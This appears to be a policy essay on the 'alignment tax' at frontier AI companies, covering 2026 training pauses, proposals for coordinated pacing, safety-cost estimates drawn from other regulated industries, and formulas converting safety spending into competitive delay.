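OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety frameworks that take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow weaker safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would still have to announce any such change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

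Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause. It did so because of what rivals might do, whereas OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

Still, both companies slowed down that summer. OpenAI said its framework required it to slow work on Astra, while Anthropic paused training even though it had made no promise that required it to. So a framework's wording doesn't seem to predict very well whether a company will accept a short delay. The wording may matter more in a long delay, when managers can see a rival catching up and need a reason to keep waiting.

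The companies' public statements are an even weaker guide. In mid-August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents reported in late July.

### Asking everyone to slow down

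The incidents also prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

At the start of September, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It has to be lawful because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to, a problem the chemical industry's association also faced. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments by mid-September.

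If AI companies slowed down together, they would share the burden instead of leaving it to the cautious ones. A shared slowdown could also preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller rivals, and a reputation for safety is useful to companies about to go public. The leaders may sincerely want a slowdown and still prefer a version that protects their position.

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes financial pressure in the other direction. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and investors would expect steadily better models. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers will have to earn a profit on their share of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the top companies should stop using their vast computing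 power to improve their models, which none of them has offered to do.

Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused, what it is doing with the freed-up computers, or whether it will pause again when a rival is closer.

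Players in the AI race experiment tended to copy each other's choices, and the two companies may have done the same. Nolan observes that they now seem to be competing to look more careful while trying not to fall behind. That would be encouraging if it lasted, but so far caution has meant a delay of only a few weeks.

### Did cautious companies fall behind?

Anthropic did not lose ground in rankings of the best models after it restricted Fable 5, which suggests that caution was not a severe competitive handicap. Fable 5 came first on an index of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, even though a weaker Claude model answered about 8% of the questions. On November 17, 2026, the same firm ranked a newer version, Fable 5.2, first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Both companies had paused training and released models late earlier that year.

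This is only weak evidence that caution does little competitive harm. In the race model described at the start, a developer with a big lead can be careful and still win, so we would expect careful companies at the top even if caution slowed them a lot. Anthropic may also have better researchers, or may have built the right product for programmers at the right time. With only a handful of leading companies, we can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of their attitude to safety.

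A high ranking also doesn't show that a company is winning customers. Some customers care more about price, and open-weight models can be cheaper to run. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Mills reports that the leading developers have to keep their customers from switching to open-weight models.

If customers do switch to open models, safety filters may have little to do with it. An overhead of 1% is too small to explain a large difference in price, and some customers consider open models safer. Filters matter more to people whose work they block. A biologist whose questions Fable 5 won't answer could run an open model instead, and the open model's developer couldn't filter the conversation. Leakage from cautious AI companies is most plausible in cases like this, though it would affect a few fields much more than the rest of the market.

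Fable 5's withdrawal in June could have been a better test, because the government imposed it regardless of how well Anthropic was doing. If customers had left for a rival and stayed there, that would have suggested that even short delays are expensive. But Anthropic's main competitor couldn't take full advantage, because its own GPT-5.6 was also late.

The change to the biology filters in August is more promising. Anthropic could compare how much biologists and programmers used Fable 5 before and after it. If biologists' use rose much faster, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the business lost to the broader filters. Anthropic's talent or reputation couldn't easily explain that difference, because both groups used the same company's model.

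## How large might the alignment tax be, judged from these industries?

Nobody has measured the whole alignment tax at an AI company. Safety costs in older industries are a rough substitute, but researchers have compared them with very different totals.

| Cost | Size | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EU laws on chemical makers | 2% | turnover | Maroulis and colleagues |
| The same laws | 12% | value added | Maroulis and colleagues |
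| The same laws | up to 30% | gross operating surplus | Maroulis and colleagues |
| REACH registration | about 0.05% | sales | ChemSec |
| US air pollution rules, polluting plants | 4.8% | productivity | Greenstone and colleagues |
| The same rules, organic chemicals | about 17% | productivity | Greenstone and colleagues |
| Complying with drug approval | 13–80% | capitalised development cost | calculated from Sertkaya and colleagues |
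| FDA review of a drug | 16.2 months | time | Sertkaya and colleagues |
| Being first with a new kind of device | 7.2 extra months | time | Stern |
| One more point of bank capital | about 0.4% | annual profits | Manela |
| Airport baggage screening | 6% | passenger numbers | Blalock and colleagues |
| Draft EU rules for AI models | 0.07–1.34% | investment in one model | The Future Society |
| Anthropic's safety filters | 1–23.7% | computing power to run a model | Anthropic |

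Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The first three rows express the same €9.5 billion a year as shares of different totals, so their average of about 15% is meaningless. The bank figure is the cost of one further step, whereas the chemical figures cover everything the law already requires. The range for drugs is wide because nobody knows how many trials companies would run without the FDA. We also can't combine months with percentages without knowing what a month is worth.

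For AI, the most useful figure would be the share of a developer's whole budget that goes to safety. Turnover, productivity and investment are reasonable substitutes for the budget, because measuring the cost against any of them relates it to roughly everything a firm uses. Profit is a poor substitute, because even a small cost is a large share of a thin profit.

### Three cases for AI

An AI law could require developers only to test their models and document the results. It could also make them change how they train or run models, or forbid them to release a model until a regulator approves it.

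Paperwork and testing would probably cost a large developer 0.1–1% of its budget. The chemical industry is the best guide. REACH registration cost about 0.05% of sales, and all administrative work under EU law cost about 0.2% of turnover. The Future Society's estimates for large AI models are similar. I set the upper end at 1% in case official estimates are several times too low. I have more confidence in this range than in the other two, because even a fivefold error would leave the cost fairly small. Small developers could pay several percent.

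Rules that change how a product is made cost more. Evidence from chemicals and other manufacturing suggests they cost a typical firm 2–5% and the worst-affected industry about 17%, so I use 5% as my central estimate for AI and 25% as a pessimistic one. The overhead of Anthropic's filters fell from the top of that range to the bottom as its engineers improved them, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower than 5%.

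Some people want developers to spend more than that. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The main burden of approval before release is delay, and the closest comparison is drugs and medical devices. Reviews have taken 16 months on average for drugs, but only about six months for Baidu's chatbot and several weeks for GPT-5.6. One to six months seems a fair range for AI, with 16 months as an extreme, though this is largely a guess because there are so few precedents.

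*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for advanced AI, cites a report that OpenAI pressured its safety team to rush through tests to meet a launch date.

### From cost to lost time

To convert a cost into a delay, we need to know how fast AI developers are progressing. Researchers often measure this progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better software and data. If better software halves the computing power a model needs, effective compute doubles.

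Suppose a developer's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and it gives up a share x of its compute for safety. It then has 1 − x of what it would otherwise have had. It reaches its old level d years late, when growth has made up the difference and (1 − x) × g^d = 1. Solving for d gives:

d = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g)

If effective compute grows fourfold each year, using 5% of it for safety delays a developer by about 14 days, and using 25% delays it by about 76 days. A developer that keeps using 5% for safety stays about 14 days behind rather than losing another 14 days each year.

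The right value of g is uncertain. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Software adds to that growth, but *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of its contribution range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Combining fivefold growth in computing power with tenfold growth from software gives fiftyfold growth a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative tenfold for hardware, spending and software together.

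Growth could also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top developers may use so much of the world's supply that they can grow only as fast as chip production. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 1% for safety | 5% | 17% | 25% |
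|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (chip supply alone) | 4 days | 20 days | 74 days | 115 days |
| 4× | 3 days | 14 days | 49 days | 76 days |
| 5× (training compute alone) | 2 days | 12 days | 42 days | 65 days |
| 10× | 2 days | 8 days | 30 days | 46 days |
| 50× | 1 day | 5 days | 17 days | 27 days |

Safety work sets a developer back by less time when its compute is growing fast, because it makes up the lost ground sooner. The same formula can convert a delay into an equivalent loss of compute. At fivefold annual growth, a one-month delay is equivalent to losing 13% of compute, and a six-month delay to losing 55%. Approval requirements could therefore hold developers back much more than the other two kinds of rule. But they delay sales more than research, since a developer can train its next model while the regulator examines the last one.

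The formula assumes that safety takes the same share from everything a developer does. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead considers a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. If the company moves another five points from capability research to safety, capability research loses a tenth of its compute. At fourfold growth, the formula then gives a delay of 28 days instead of 14. If the five points come from serving customers, research isn't delayed, but the company has less to sell.

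A new safety cost also takes time to have its full effect, because the developer starts out level and falls behind gradually. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving research compute lengthens 18 months of development by 4.1 months. The formula gives six months for the same cut, and Gan's figure would approach that only over a much longer period.

### How far apart are the developers?

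Whether these delays would make a developer less competitive depends on how close its rivals are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

At 14 points a year, a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks. At fivefold growth, a 5% safety cost that only the leader paid would use up about a quarter of that lead, and a 25% cost would put the leader behind. However, the scores are too imprecise to show for certain who is ahead. The 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide, which is over five months of progress.

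Other developers are further behind. The best models that Meta and xAI released in July 2026 scored about 154. Epoch AI's data show that an OpenAI model had passed that score seven months earlier. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. A 25% safety cost would have used up about two-thirds of o1's lead.

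The quality of a developer's engineering may matter more than any of these burdens. A company that gives up 25% of its compute needs 1.33 times as much compute to make up for it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The leading companies are probably much closer to each other, but a better training method could still easily offset a 5% loss from safety work.

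### Where AI differs

AI models go out of date much faster than drugs or aircraft. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models held Epoch AI's top score in turn, and a new one took over every seven or eight weeks on average. If one developer had to wait six months for approval and its rivals did not, about three newer models could overtake its model before it went on sale. A drug company usually has a patent to protect it from copies during a long review. Experience with drugs may therefore understate how much a one-sided delay would hurt an AI company.

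Foreign rivals would have to follow an American approval rule to sell in the United States, but limits on how American companies train their models wouldn't bind them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A 25% cost paid only by American developers would erase about half of the shortest gap, assuming fivefold growth.

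The methods for making AI safe are also less settled. A chemical company can often buy equipment that has worked elsewhere, but nobody knows how much safety an AI developer gets for its money. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's papers, studies how to pace AI development when the productivity of safety research is unknown. In Gan's model of competing developers, the chance of a catastrophe during the race is 89% if safety research is three-quarters as productive as Gan assumes, and 44% if it is twice as productive. Other industries' spending is therefore a poor guide to how much AI developers would need to spend to be safe.

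An AI disaster could also cost more than any developer could pay, which would weaken liability as a reason to be careful.

### How much is being first worth?

Even a 12-day delay could be too long if the first company to succeed takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. It assumes that the winner gains decisive power over the loser, and concludes that competitors will cut safety to go faster.

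Short leads at the top are some evidence against that assumption, but a lead could last longer once AI does most of the work of improving AI. RAND warns that governments could overreact to a lead that won't last or fail to notice one that will.

Gan takes a middle position in the model of competing developers, where a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by 2.5. By Gan's formula, a company level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning. Falling 12 days behind lowers that to 32.7%, 65 days to 29.9%, and six months to about 24%. Gan chose the value of a head start, rather than measuring it, so that competing companies would put half of their compute into capability research.

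In the same model, three competing companies finish development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all of them and maximised their joint profits would lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If one company alone slowed down that much, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

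Gan applies this result to an accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

These numbers depend heavily on their assumptions. The 75% risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The companies in the model also care only about the prize at the end, not revenue along the way. If a rule makes them all spend 25% of their compute on safety, they put the other 75% into research and leave none for serving customers. A real company that did this would soon run out of money.

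Gan's other model accounts for customers but has only one company. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during development, the extra safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. The company should do more of this research early, because early findings protect more of the later work. Whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much compute the company could turn over to customers once development ended. Gan cites one leading developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less.

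### More rivals and pickier customers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect a net loss from reaching AGI. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from any disaster its rivals caused, so it might as well try to win.

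UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research that is more optimistic than Gan about what one careful company can achieve. According to that research, if the company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. The research also finds that restricting compute can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety. In that case, a safety rule that used up a company's resources without making its AI safer could do harm.

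Customers may also demand safety for their own sake. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The businesses pay for the chatbot's mistakes, so they have a reason to make it safer, and competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The developer may spend too little, because its customers get part of the benefit. Tsoy considers only everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that how AI companies choose to make money could raise or lower users' demand for safety.

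*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can make products less safe. It models one AI developer and one business that adapts the developer's technology. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4 of revenue, split equally between the two firms, and each firm's cost is the square of the units of safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 1 unit and earns a profit of 3, and the product has 2 units of safety.

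Now a regulator requires the business to sell a product with at least 1.8 units. The developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the business has to make up the difference. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8, while the developer's profit rises to 3.6 and the business's falls to 0.36. If the regulator also requires the developer to add at least 1 unit, safety returns to 2. (Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split, which this example leaves out.)

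Tsoy found no such effect in a model with several competing businesses and a different formula for the cost of accidents, so we can't assume that weak rules usually backfire. But in both models, a minimum standard for the developer makes the final product safer.
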